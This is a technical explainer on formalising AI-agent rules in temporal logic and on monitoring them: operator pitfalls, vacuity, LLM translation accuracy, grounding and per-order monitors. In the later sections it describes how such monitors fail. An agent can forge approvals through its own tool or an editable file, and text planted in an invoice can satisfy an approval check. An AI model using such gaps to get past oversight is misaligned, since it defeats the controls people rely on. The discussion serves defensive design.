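Some learners go further and expect the condition to fail at the moment the event happens. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this reading with the usual one. One of its example rules is "no cookie until the homework is done". On the stricter reading, the child would have to eat a cookie at the moment the homework is done.

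It is also unclear whether the approval has to come. *Generalizing Exception Constructions*, a linguistics paper on "until" in Romance languages, includes the Italian for "John ate until Mary watched TV". A speaker can add that John went on eating, but the paper marks it as unacceptable to add that Mary did not watch TV. LTL's U likewise requires the event to happen but lets the condition continue. However, the Italian sentence reports something in the past, while a rule governs what an agent does in the future. An agent can clearly obey "do not pay until a person approves" even if the person refuses, so reports are weak evidence for choosing U over W in a rule.

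Writers who don't want to suggest that a payment will follow can use "before" instead of "until". *Liminal Until* (Condoravdi and Francez, 2018) reports that "few people managed to leave before Hungary closed its border and no one afterwards" is fine, but the same sentence with "until" is not. "Make no payment before an approval" should therefore be less likely to sound like a promise of payment, although the paper's examples are also statements, not instructions.

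### "Unless", "before", "only after" and "and then"

| Sentence | Tempting formula | Trace that exposes it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not pay unless a person approves | G(pay → approve) | False on "approve, pay" | ¬pay W approve |
| Get an approval before you pay | F(approve ∧ F pay) | True on "pay, approve, pay" | ¬pay W approve |
| Pay only after an approval | G(approve → F pay) | True on "pay" | ¬pay W approve |
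| Verify the bank details and then pay | F(verify ∧ pay) | False on "verify, pay" | F(verify ∧ X F pay) |

"Unless" can refer to an earlier event or to the situation at the moment of the action. An approval is an earlier event, so it fits weak until, which is sometimes called "unless". "Do not pay unless the supplier's account is active" concerns the moment of payment, so its formula is G(pay → active). The formula ¬pay W active would be wrong because it allows payments after the account has been active once, even if it is now inactive.

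The event after "unless" can come later than the action. "Reverse every payment unless a manager confirms it" allows the manager to confirm after the payment, so the formula is G(pay → F(confirm ∨ reverse)).

A rule that requires approval before payment is easy to mistranslate as F(approve ∧ F pay), because the sentence mentions an approval and then a payment. The formula requires only one approval with a payment at the same step or later. It allows any number of unapproved payments before that approval, and it is false if the approver refuses and the agent correctly pays nothing.

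The word "only" turns a response rule, "after an approval, pay", into a precedence rule, "pay only after an approval". Someone who translates the precedence rule as a response rule gets a formula that never forbids a payment.

Some people in the 2022 study mistranslated "and then" because LTL's ∧ applies both sides to the same step. They wrote x ∧ y where they needed x ∧ X y. Others made the same mistake with →, assuming that its right side refers to the next step. PSL has a form of implication that works this way, and Greenman and colleagues suggest adding a matching form of "and". For the payment agent, x ∧ X y would be too strict, because the agent might read a file between the verification and the payment. The repair in the table allows this gap, but it also requires both a verification and a payment. If the sentence is only meant as a restriction, ¬pay W verify is better.

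### "Approved" as a moment or a state

One question in the 2022 study included the phrase "Blue will turn on". The researchers meant F blue, which is true if the blue light is on now or later. Some participants wrote ¬blue ∧ F blue, which also requires the light to be off now. The researchers accepted this as a reasonable reading.

"Approved" has the same ambiguity. It can describe the moment somebody approves, or the state that lasts from then until somebody withdraws the approval. In the table, "approve" stands for the moment and "approved" for the state. Each step has at most one event.

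| Form of the rule | With "approve" | With "approved" |
|---|---|---|
| G(pay → …) | Forbids every payment | Correct |
| ¬pay W … | Correct if nobody withdraws approvals | True on "approve, revoke, pay" |

Each form is right for only one of the two kinds of proposition. In the bottom right case, "approved" is true at step 0, which ends the ban for good, even though "approved" is no longer true by the time of the payment.

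A formula for a duty can also be wrong because it uses a state instead of an event. Suppose that every approval must lead to an email to the supplier, and somebody writes G(approved → F email). On the finished run "approve, email, read", the invoice is still approved at the last step, but no email comes at that step or later, so the formula is false even though the agent sent the email. The correct formula is G(approve → F email), where "approve" is true only at the step when the agent approves the invoice. If the log records only the state, approved ∧ ¬Y approved can replace "approve", because it is true only at the step when the state begins.

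### Rules that are true because nothing happened

G(request → (¬pay W approve)) bans payments after every request until somebody approves. On a run that consists of a single payment and no request, it is true. This is vacuous satisfaction: the formula is true only because the situation it is about never arose. To cover payments without a request, the rule needs a ban from the start of the run as well:

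(¬pay W approve) ∧ G(request → (¬pay W approve))

People who verify hardware and software have known about this problem for decades. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant first defined it formally in 1994, under the name "antecedent failure", for rules of the form "always, if p then q" in a system where p never happens. Beer and colleagues extended the idea to other temporal formulas and found an efficient way to detect such cases. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Kupferman and Vardi then gave a more general definition, in which a formula is vacuously true if it is true but some part of it makes no difference to the result.

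One way to test whether part of a formula affects the result is to replace that part with "false" and check again. In G(request → (¬pay W approve)), replacing the ban on paying before approval with "false" gives G(request → false), which is equivalent to G ¬request. If every run of the system satisfies that formula, no run contains a request and the ban never mattered. "False" is the hardest condition to satisfy, so a formula that is true with "false" in place of the ban would be true with any other condition there.

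The test also works for the basic payment rule. Replacing "approve" with "false" in ¬pay W approve gives G ¬pay. If every test run satisfies G ¬pay, the agent never paid, so the runs have not shown that it waits for approval.

One run without requests is no cause for concern, but if a thousand logs contain none, the program that builds the traces may well be faulty. For example, somebody may have renamed the tool that reads requests, so "request" is never true any more.

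Model checkers now commonly include vacuity checks, but *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes that some definitions of vacuity need algorithms that take a lot of computation, and that users don't regard every vacuity as a problem. A rule about revoked approvals, for instance, will be vacuous in any week when nobody revokes one. The result can also depend on how the writer phrases the formula. Suppose that every run of a system contains an approval followed by a payment. If we write the payment rule as (¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay, the test reports that G ¬pay makes no difference. It can't report this for the equivalent formula ¬pay W approve, which doesn't contain G ¬pay.

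*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* looks for vacuity in the formulas themselves, without checking them against a system. A simple case is (¬pay W approve) ∧ G ¬pay. The second rule forbids all payments, so the approval in the first has no effect. Whoever wrote these rules probably didn't intend both.

Programs that run AI agents often contain checks that are not written in temporal logic, such as a command that must succeed before the agent may finish. *Bounded Loops* argues that these checks can also pass vacuously, and that there is no automatic way to test them for vacuity. For example, a check that all tests pass may succeed because the test suite is empty.

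### Rules that conflict when nobody approves

Suppose a company has two rules, "do not pay until a person approves" and "pay every request". Together they become:

(¬pay W approve) ∧ G(request → F pay)

A program that looks for contradictions finds none, because "request, approve, pay" satisfies both rules. But if the first request is refused and approval never comes, the agent has to either violate the ban by paying or violate the duty by not paying.

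A formula is realizable if the agent can make it true whatever everyone else does. This formula is satisfiable but not realizable, because the agent does not control the approver. LTL also cannot express that the ban matters more than the duty, since both are parts of one formula and violating either makes it false.

It might seem enough to assume that approvals always come, and to make the duty conditional on that:

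G(request → F approve) → G(request → F pay)

The formula is true on the run "request, approve, request, refuse" because the second request is never approved. The first request was approved, but the agent never paid it. A single refusal cancels the duty to pay for the whole run, which is another case of vacuous satisfaction.

A better repair changes what the agent has to do. G(request → F(pay ∨ notify)) lets it either pay or tell the sender that it will not pay, and it can always tell the sender without anybody's help. Alternatively, the duty can start with the approval, as in G(approve → F pay). If approvers can revoke approvals, the sequence "approve, revoke" makes that formula conflict with the ban again, so it should be G(approve → F(pay ∨ revoke)).

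### A three-sentence policy

A company might have a policy that its payment agent handles only one invoice per run, to keep approvals for different invoices separate.

1. Do not pay until a manager approves the invoice.
2. If a manager revokes an approval, do not pay unless a manager approves again.
3. Every request must lead to a payment or a notice to the sender.

The runs end, so the formulas use LTLf. Each step has at most one event, and "approve" and "revoke" are moments.

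| Sentence | Bad translation | Correct translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G(¬pay U approve) | ¬pay W approve |
| 2 | revoke → (¬pay W approve) | G(revoke → (¬pay W approve)) |
| 3 | F(request → (pay ∨ notify)) | G(request → F(pay ∨ notify)) |

The first bad formula has an unnecessary "always" and uses until where the rule needs weak until. The second lacks an "always", so it applies only if the run starts with a revocation. The third has "eventually" around an implication, so any step without a request makes it true.

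| Run | Does it obey the policy? | Bad formulas that are false | Correct formulas that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| request, approve, pay | yes | 1 | none |
| request, ask, notify | yes | 1 | none |
| request, approve, revoke, approve, pay | yes | 1 | none |
| request, approve, revoke, pay | no | 1 | 2 |
| request, approve | no | none | 3 |

The bad translation rejects all three runs that obey the policy. It also rejects the run with a payment after a revocation, but only because formula 1 rejects every payment. It accepts only the last run, where the agent ignores an approved request.

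The correct formulas match the three sentences, but the sentences are incomplete. "Request, approve, pay, pay" satisfies all three formulas, although the company surely doesn't want to pay the same invoice twice. It can add ¬F(pay ∧ X F pay), which allows at most one payment. "Request, notify" also satisfies them, so an agent could turn down every invoice without asking a manager. To prevent that, the policy needs a fourth sentence, such as "ask a manager about every request", which becomes G(request → F ask).

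## How often people and language models mistranslate rules

Even people who know LTL often write the wrong formula. In a 2022 study by Greenman and colleagues, students got 47% of their translations from English into LTL wrong, and researchers got 28% wrong. Language models also mistranslate rules, and studies have tested some remedies.

### Four rounds of tests with students and researchers

The 2022 study had four rounds:

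1. Ninety students on an applied logic course wrote test questions and answered each other's. The answers suggested 15 possible misconceptions.
2. Fifty-seven students on the next year's course answered 19 questions each.
3. Twenty-nine researchers answered nine questions each, drawn at random from almost the same set. Most of them worked at least partly in formal methods.
4. Eleven students from a later year answered 19 questions while explaining their reasoning aloud, which helped the interviewer tell careless slips from real misunderstandings.

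From the second round on, participants wrote LTL formulas for English sentences, described formulas in English, and judged whether a given run satisfied a given formula.

A program checked the students' formulas in rounds 2 and 4 by testing whether they were equivalent to the right answer, so an unusual but correct formula counted as correct. The researchers marked the rest by hand. Two of the researchers developed a list of error types over eight sessions, then tested it by labelling 28 formulas separately. Their agreement was 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

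| Round | Participants | English to LTL, wrong answers | LTL to English, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 3 | 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 4 | 11 students | 47% | 24% |

The researchers' 28% comes from only 58 formulas, two per person.

Writing formulas looks about twice as hard as reading them, but some of the difference may come from how the answers were marked. A formula can be checked for equivalence to the right answer, but an English description can be too vague to mark wrong. For example, someone who describes Red U Green as "red is on until green is on" has only replaced the symbol with a word. Judging runs was a way to find misunderstandings that such answers hide.

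### How people misread until

Some participants read until as weak until, so they thought the ending event didn't have to happen. Others thought the condition had to stop holding when the event happened. The table shows how many answers contained each mistake.

| Mistake | Task | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading until as weak until | Judging runs | 29 | 2 | 9 |
| Reading until as weak until | LTL to English | 26 | 2 | 6 |
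| Thinking the condition must stop | Judging runs | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Thinking the condition must stop | LTL to English | 15 | 1 | 5 |

In discussing the LTL-to-English answers, Greenman and colleagues write that nine of the eleven students in round 4 read until as weak until, but their table for that task lists only six such answers. They do not explain the difference. The sentence probably refers to the task of judging runs, for which the count is nine.

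One of the formulas participants had to describe was (Red U Blue) ∧ G Red, which means that the red light is always on and the blue light comes on at some point. Anyone who reads until as weak until will think it means only that the red light is always on, because G Red is enough to satisfy a weak until. The formula will look like a contradiction to anyone who thinks the red light must go off when the blue one comes on.

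A reviewer who misreads until as weak until would accept ¬pay U approve for the payment agent without realizing that a refused payment would violate it.

Hardly anyone made either mistake when writing formulas, but many of their formulas misused until in other ways. A correct formula can also hide a misunderstanding. For example, someone who writes (x U y) ∧ F y may have added F y because they think x U y doesn't require y to happen.

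### What the error rates can and cannot tell us

The study was designed to find misunderstandings, so its error rates probably overstate how often people get ordinary rules wrong. For the later rounds, the researchers chose the questions that had produced the most misconceptions in round 1.

Some of the English sentences were also ambiguous. In round 2, 18 of the 285 formulas were correct under another reasonable reading of the sentence. If the 47% includes these formulas, ambiguous wording may account for up to six percentage points of it. The notation for runs in that round also confused some participants, and 13 answers showed clear signs of this.

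Most participants were students on the same course with the same teacher, and all of them wrote formulas about simple devices without a tool to test what the formulas meant. An engineer with a model checker might notice more mistakes, but Greenman and colleagues point out that a tool won't find a mistake if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

### The later study, with runs that end

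The same group's 2024 study is more relevant to AI agents because it includes LTLf, the version of LTL for runs that end. Greenman and colleagues tested how well people understood LTLf in two classes at a British university and among people connected with a research symposium on LTLf. They also tested beginners at an American university on ordinary LTL, before and after their first lecture on it.

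| Group | People | Judging runs, wrong | Describing formulas, wrong | Writing formulas, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British students, 2023 | 22 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| British students, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners before the lecture | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Beginners after the lecture | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

In every group, writing formulas was the hardest of these tasks and judging runs was the easiest. The groups are harder to compare because they answered different sets of questions. The researchers did worse than the British students, but the students did the test as homework, soon after lectures on LTL and LTLf. The researchers got no explanation of LTLf, and many answered during a 15-minute session at the symposium. The beginners hardly improved at writing formulas, but their second test was harder.

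The British students and the researchers usually had to answer each question twice, once for LTL and once for LTLf, so one misunderstanding could count as two errors. Across all groups, 14 people wrote the 24 wrong formulas for "exactly once".

Participants also made a new type of mistake with runs that end. In 31 answers, they required too many or too few steps, for example by using strong next where the rule needed weak next.

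### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Tests of language models need to check separately whether a formula is valid LTL and whether it means the right thing. A parser can check the first, and a program can check the second by comparing the formula with a correct one. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if no run satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ and no run satisfies ψ ∧ ¬φ. Comparing their text would be too strict, because formulas such as ¬pay W approve and approve R (¬pay ∨ approve) look different but mean the same thing.

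*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports validity and meaning as separate scores and uses Spot to test equivalence. *LTLGuard* (2026) shows how different the two scores can be. The system combines several aids, such as forcing a language model to follow the grammar of LTL and giving it relevant examples. With Mistral-7B, a small model, valid formulas rose from 10.0% to 92.8%, and correct ones from 7.1% to 38.5%. Subtracting these figures gives the share of formulas that were valid but wrong:

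| Result | Simplest version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid formula | 90.0% | 7.2% |
| Valid formula, wrong meaning | 2.9% | 54.3% |
| Correct formula | 7.1% | 38.5% |

The full version produced over five times as many correct formulas, but also many more valid formulas with the wrong meaning. Somebody will notice an invalid formula because a monitor can't load it, but a monitor will load these without an error.

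The models in these tests are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so stronger models may do better. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes more recent models as already accurate enough to be useful in practice, even with only a few examples and no special training. They still made systematic mistakes, such as often reversing the implication in one requirement. Reversing the payment rule G(pay → O approve) in this way would give G(O approve → pay), which requires a payment at every step from the first approval onwards.

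The same paper found that requirements were not always equally hard for models and people. The researchers had rated one requirement hard, but all the models got a perfect score on it because its wording closely matched common LTL patterns. Another requirement, about checking messages and correcting errors, looked simple but needed more careful reasoning.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports a much lower figure for one benchmark, where only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning. Those translations were into PDDL, a language for describing parts of a planning problem such as the available actions, the starting situation and the goal. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well models translate a rule such as "do not pay until a person approves" into LTL.

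### Connecting the formula to real events

A formula with the right operators can still refer to the wrong events. Grounding means deciding which tool calls, outputs or messages make a proposition true. Suppose a model grounds "a person approves" in the call that sends the approver a message. The rule then allows the agent to pay as soon as it has asked for approval, whatever the answer is.

To measure this separately, *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, a benchmark of thousands of sentences about a warehouse, traffic lights, and search and rescue. In one part of the test, placeholders stand for the events, so the model only has to find the right logical structure. In another, the model has to match descriptions to events, for example by working out that "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage"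 means search(wine_glass).

The table shows the best result for each part and for the whole process.

| Scenario | Structure correct | Single events matched correctly | All events in a sentence matched correctly | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 100% | 82.3% | 68.6% | 54.4% |
| Traffic lights | 100% | 69.5% | 51.4% | 60.1% |
| Warehouse | 100% | 34.4% | 13.0% | 46.2% |

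The perfect scores for structure come from NL2TL, a system that uses T5, a small model trained for this task. These scores are less impressive than they look, because every sentence follows one of 43 patterns. The choice of system also made a big difference. GPT-4.1-mini got 88% to 92% of the structures right in the nl2spec system, but only 37% to 42% in NL2LTL.

The scores for the whole process look too high. In the warehouse, 46.2% of formulas counted as correct, although the best method matched all the events in only 13.0% of sentences. The scores seem to come from an easier test, though the paper describes them as the accuracy of the final formulas. Eight of the nine whole-process scores are identical to those from a test with two runs per sentence. A formula passes that test if it is true on a run that obeys the sentence and false on one that breaks it.

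A wrongly grounded formula can pass such a test. Suppose the two runs for the payment rule are "request, approve, pay" and "pay". The formula ¬pay W request uses "request" where it should use "approve", but it is still true on the first run and false on the second. A third run, "request, pay", would expose the mistake, because the formula is true on it even though the payment was never approved.

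### Voting over several translations

Since language models can give different answers to the same question, one remedy is to ask for many translations and choose the most common meaning. Wu, Xiong and colleagues, in *SELP* (2025), did this for commands to robots:

1. A language model explains and rephrases the command in 20 ways.
2. A second model, trained to write LTL, produces 10 formulas for each version, which makes 200 in total.
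3. Spot groups the formulas that are equivalent.
4. The system chooses a formula from the largest group.

The vote improved accuracy on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| Drone navigation | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| Moving blocks on a table | 87.4% | 95.2% |
| OSM (navigation) | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| Cleanup World | 91.0% | 96.0% |

The first two datasets are new. A program generated the formulas, and language models then rephrased descriptions of the formulas. The model was trained on sentences produced in nearly the same way, which probably made the test easier. The last two datasets contain crowdsourced commands, and voting helped there too.

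Voting works best when the translations contain different mistakes. If each of three translations has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that at least two are right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. If all three always have the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

Wu and colleagues say that voting gives high confidence if a model is right more than half the time. An average above 50% is not enough, because the model may usually be wrong on some commands. If each of the 200 formulas had an independent 88% chance of being right, the largest group would almost never be wrong. In the drone tests, the largest group was wrong for 2% of commands, so the mistakes were not independent.

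*SELP* translates "Don't visit the black room before the orange room" as ¬black_room U orange_room. The U also requires the drone to visit the orange room, which does no harm in this task because the drone has to go there anyway. But a model that learned from such examples might also translate the payment rule as ¬pay U approve. All 200 translations could then agree on the wrong operator, and the formula would count a refusal as a violation.

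Voting over more translations can't settle whether "do not pay until a person approves" requires the approval to come eventually, because the wording leaves that open. Agreement among the translations shows only how the model usually reads the sentence, not what the person who wrote the rule meant.

### Checking against fixed restrictions

If a company already has a safety rule in LTL, a program can check whether a new formula allows runs that break it. Suppose the fixed rule is ¬pay W approve (no payment before approval), and a model translates a new instruction, "pay every request", as G(request → F pay). The program finds the run "request, pay", which satisfies the new formula but breaks the fixed rule. It gives this counterexample to the model, which might then add the ban on payment before approval to its formula.

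*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) tested this method on 50 driving tasks. The system, AutoSafeLTL, uses GPT-4 to translate the task, explain any counterexample and revise the formula. It repeats the process up to 25 times.

Before the corrections, 98% of the formulas broke the fixed rule. Afterwards none did, but a working check guarantees this, because the system only outputs formulas that pass it. The completion rate is more informative. The system produced a formula for only 36 of the 50 tasks. Some failures came from crashes in the checking tools, and some tasks had no solution that satisfied the rule. Li and colleagues report that 88% of the final formulas matched the original instructions. If that means 88% of the 36, the system produced a compliant and faithful formula for about 32 of the 50 tasks.

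A formula can pass the check even if it rules out part of the task. For the payment agent, G ¬pay satisfies the fixed rule but stops the agent from paying anything. Even a contradictory formula passes, because no run satisfies it, so there is no counterexample.

Something like this happens in the paper's main example, where the driver must first go straight for 200 metres. The first formula requires this with F straight_200m. In the final version, this part has become F straight_200m ∨ G ¬straight_200m, which is true if the driver goes straight for 200 metres at some point or never does. Every run satisfies this, so the formula no longer requires the first part of the route.

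The fixed rule in this example, A → G(straight_1km ∧ arrive_destination), is also strange. A describes a permitted order of turns, and if A is true, the car has to be arriving at its destination at every step, including the first. Hardly any sensible route could satisfy this, so the 98% violation rate may reflect a badly written rule more than bad translations.

As printed, the final formula allows a run that breaks the fixed rule. If the destination is on the left at step 1 and nothing else ever happens, the final formula is true but the fixed rule is false, because A is true and the car never arrives. One of the formulas may be misprinted, or the check may be faulty. Either way, somebody still has to check that the fixed rule is the intended one.

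### Asking the author about particular runs

The person who wrote a rule knows what it is supposed to mean but may not be able to read LTL. A tool can show that person a run in plain language and let them decide whether it should be allowed. When two translations differ in meaning, a program can find a run on which only one of them is true. For ¬pay U approve and ¬pay W approve, one such run is "request, refuse". The tool can then display the question, "If the approver refuses and the agent never pays, has the agent broken the rule?"

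Greenman and colleagues suggest that tools show example runs, but their studies don't measure whether this improves formulas. English and colleagues also propose using example runs as feedback during translation, but don't test the idea. The 2024 study gives it some indirect support, since participants made far fewer mistakes when judging runs than when writing formulas. However, they were comparing runs with a formula, which is a different task from comparing runs with their own intentions.

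If all the translations share a mistake, comparing them won't produce a useful question. A tool could instead compare the chosen formula with versions that correct common mistakes. For example, if all the translations are G(¬pay W approve), the tool can compare that formula with ¬pay W approve. The rule's author can then be asked, "If a person approves and then the agent pays, has the agent broken the rule?" If the author answers no, the formula shouldn't include the G.

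## Rules about a particular user, order or file

Suppose the payment agent handles several purchase orders in one run. A manager approves order 17, and then the agent pays order 42, which nobody approved. The formula ¬pay W approve is true on this run because an approval came before the payment, and the formula doesn't require both events to concern the same order. If a description of the run left out the order numbers, the rule's author wouldn't see the gap from reading it.

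Users and files raise the same problem. An agent might confirm one customer's identity and then open another customer's account, or delete a different file from the one it got permission to delete.

### Why propositional LTL cannot match values

If the company knows all its orders in advance, it can give each one its own propositions:

(¬pay₁₇ W approve₁₇) ∧ (¬pay₄₂ W approve₄₂)

This formula is false on the run above, as it should be. But a formula has a fixed length and new orders keep arriving, so when order 43 comes in, the formula does not restrict it.

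More elaborate propositions don't help. A proposition can test details of a step, such as whether the order number is even or the amount exceeds $400. Suppose a formula uses n propositions, each of which depends only on the step itself.

1. The n propositions can distinguish at most 2ⁿ kinds of step.
2. If there are more than 2ⁿ orders, two of them, a and b, have approvals that make exactly the same propositions true.
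3. The runs "approve a, pay a" and "approve b, pay a" therefore look identical to the formula, which has the same value on both.
4. Only "approve a, pay a" obeys the rule, so the formula is wrong on one of the two runs.

The program that builds the trace could compare the order numbers and mark every payment without a matching approval as "mismatch". The rule would then be G ¬mismatch. This works, but the actual rule is now in the program, so nobody can check it by reading the formula.

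According to *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011), someone writing such a rule wants to state it for one generic value and add "and so on for all the other instances". LTL and the other usual notations for traces do not support this by default.

### Variables and quantifiers

First-order temporal logic replaces atomic propositions with predicates that take values. For example, pay(17) is true at a step where the agent pays order 17. The logic also has variables and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("for at least one"). Artale and colleagues treat ordinary LTL as the part of this logic without them. The payment rule becomes:

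∀x (¬pay(x) W approve(x))

The rule is true if ¬pay(d) W approve(d) is true for every order d. It is false on "approve 17, pay 42" because order 42 has a payment and no approval.

The position of the quantifier matters:

| Formula | Meaning | approve 17, pay 17 | approve 17, pay 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀x (¬pay(x) W approve(x)) | No order gets a payment before its own approval | true | false |
| (∀x ¬pay(x)) W (∃x approve(x)) | No payments until somebody approves some order | true | true |
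| ∃x (¬pay(x) W approve(x)) | At least one order obeys the rule | true | true |
| (∀x ¬pay(x)) W (∀x approve(x)) | No payments until one step approves every order | false | false |

The formula in the second row has the same gap as ¬pay W approve, even though it uses variables.

The backward-looking form is G ∀x (pay(x) → O approve(x)). *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* presents this as the typical shape of a rule for agents, in which an irreversible action on an object requires an earlier approval for that same object.

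An order number may not be enough. If a manager approves $400 for order 17 and the agent pays $4,000, the order numbers match. The rule can include the amount as a second value:

∀x ∀a (¬pay(x, a) W ∃b (approve(x, b) ∧ a ≤ b))

This rule bans a payment of amount a for order x until somebody approves at least that amount for the same order. The rule could also include the payee's bank account as a third value. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which details the approval covers.

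A program can't always check a set of rules with variables for contradictions. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) uses a first-order temporal logic that is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every formula whether any run satisfies it. The paper still builds monitors for the logic, since a monitor only has to check the run it observes. The basic payment rule avoids the problem because it has only one variable. Artale and colleagues show that satisfiability is decidable for one-variable formulas, although the memory needed can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

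### One copy of the rule for each value

A monitor can handle ∀x by keeping a separate copy of the rule for each order. It starts a copy when an order number first appears and passes each event to the copy for that order. Consider the run "approve 17, request 42, pay 42, pay 17":

| Order | Its events | ¬pay W approve |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | approve, pay | true |
| 42 | request, pay | false |

*Efficient Offline Monitoring of Linear Temporal Logic with Bit Vectors* (2020) calls the events that belong to one such value a slice. *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (2017) takes the values from the trace itself and defines the whole trace as failing if any slice fails, so order 42 is enough to reject this run.

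For ¬pay W approve, slicing gives the same answer as the formula with ∀x. Steps about other orders contain neither a payment nor an approval of this one, so leaving them out changes nothing. Other rules can change meaning:

- The rule G(X pay → approve) requires an approval in the step just before each payment. On "approve 17, approve 42, pay 17", the slice for order 17 is "approve, pay", which satisfies the rule even though another event came between the two.
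- ∀x F approve(x) requires an approval for every possible order number, including numbers that no customer has ever used. Slicing requires one only for the orders in the trace. (*AgentLTL* likewise takes the values for its quantifiers from the run.)

The formula for a slice still can't refer to the values themselves, so slicing by order number can't express the rule about amounts, which requires comparing the amount paid with the amount approved.

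Keeping copies also takes memory. A monitor for ¬pay W approve needs only a fixed number of states, but a monitor for the rule with ∀x has to store every approved order. If it discarded the copy for order 17 after the approval, it would treat a later payment for that order as a violation. It can safely discard the copy only when no further event can involve that order.

### What counts as an approval

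Even with the right variables, somebody still has to ground approve(17) in real events. When the agent asks a manager about order 17, there are at least three candidates:

- The agent sends the question.
- The messaging tool returns without an error.
- The manager answers yes.

Only the manager's yes counts as an approval. A successful return from the messaging tool shows only that the message was sent. The grounding also has to match the manager's answer to the order. In *MENTOR*, each proposition has a tool and a condition on the call, so writing a parameter such as the order number next to the proposition ties the answer to that order only if the condition checks the number.

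A rule must also specify whether failed or unclear calls count. If a transfer times out and nobody knows whether the money moved, it is safer for a ban on payments to count the attempt as a payment. A system that blocks calls has to count attempts anyway, because it must decide before the call has a result. It is also safer not to let a failed or unclear approval lift the ban.

If every payment needs its own approval, counting attempts has an awkward consequence. A transfer that fails because of a network error uses up the approval, and the agent has to ask again. Two predicates solve this, with try(x) for an attempt and paid(x) for an attempt that may have moved money:

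∀x ((¬try(x) W approve(x)) ∧ G(paid(x) → X(¬try(x) W approve(x))))

A clear failure makes only try(x) true, so the agent can use the same approval for a second attempt. A timeout makes both true, so the agent needs a new one. (On runs that end, X must be weak next.)

The log can also be wrong about events that did happen. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) models four kinds of fault between a system and its monitor: events that disappear, arrive out of order, repeat or change their content. A lost approval makes a permitted payment look like a violation. A changed order number can hide a violation. If an approval of order 17 is logged as one of order 42, an unapproved payment for order 42 looks permitted. Repeated events don't affect the basic payment rule, but a repeated payment looks like a violation if every payment needs its own approval.

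### Who can produce the approval

Suppose approve(17) is true whenever the agent calls a tool named "record approval". The agent can call this tool before paying, without asking anybody. The formula is true on that run, and the monitor reports no violation, but the rule no longer protects the company.

Text that the agent reads can have the same effect. If any tool result containing "order 17 approved" counts as an approval, a supplier can end the ban by putting those words in an invoice. The proposition becomes true when the agent opens the invoice, even if the agent doesn't follow any instructions in it.

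The remedy is to take approvals from a source that neither the agent nor the text it reads can alter. For example, the approver could press a button in a separate program, which records who pressed it, for which order and for what amount. The program should display the actual payment call, because an approver who saw only the agent's description might agree to a different payment from the one the agent makes.

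*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that works roughly this way. After the agent writes code, the system scans it for calls to sensitive tools. If it finds one, it pauses the run and resumes only after explicit approval. The operator can also configure automatic approval, in which case an approval event is no longer evidence that a person agreed.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, attach to every event the user, agent, tool or other component that produced it. A rule can then require an approval from a manager, so one from the agent or a document would not count:

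∀x (¬pay(x) W ∃m (manager(m) ∧ approve(m, x)))

Their monitor runs outside the agent, and its guarantee doesn't depend on how the language model reasons. The guarantee holds only if the recorded facts are accurate, and it doesn't cover policies that let the agent change the policy or the monitor's own state. An agent that can edit the file of approvals can add a forged approval with a manager's name on it.

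### How Agent-C matches an order to its owner

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (December 2025, by Kamath and colleagues), applies rules with values to customer service. In one of its examples, an online store's agent must confirm who a customer is before it opens an order. Agent-C's "before" rule for this allows a call that fetches an order's details only if:

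- an earlier call looked up a user by email and found one,
- the user ID it returned belongs to the owner of this order, and
- the order exists.

Leaving out the check that the order exists, the rule in first-order temporal logic is:

G ∀x (fetch(x) → ∃u (owner(x, u) ∧ Y O lookup(u)))

Here lookup(u) means that a lookup returned user u. A failed lookup returns an error message instead of a user ID, so it doesn't count. The store's database supplies owner(x, u), because the calls so far may not show who owns the order.

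Agent-C checks each proposed call before the agent makes it:

1. It reads the facts that the rules need from the database, such as the order's owner.
2. It translates the rules into first-order logic, with explicit step numbers in place of temporal operators. The "before" rule becomes "for every step t that fetches an order, there is a step t′ < t with a matching lookup".
3. It adds the calls so far and the proposed call as facts, leaving later steps open.
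4. Z3, a program that searches for ways to make a logical formula true, looks for a continuation that satisfies all the rules.
5. If Z3 finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call, even if Z3 has merely run out of time.

Suppose a customer gives an order number and the model immediately proposes to fetch the order. The fetch would be step 0, and the rule requires a lookup before it. No later call can meet that requirement, so Z3 finds no continuation that satisfies the rule, which means the proposed call would create a bad prefix.

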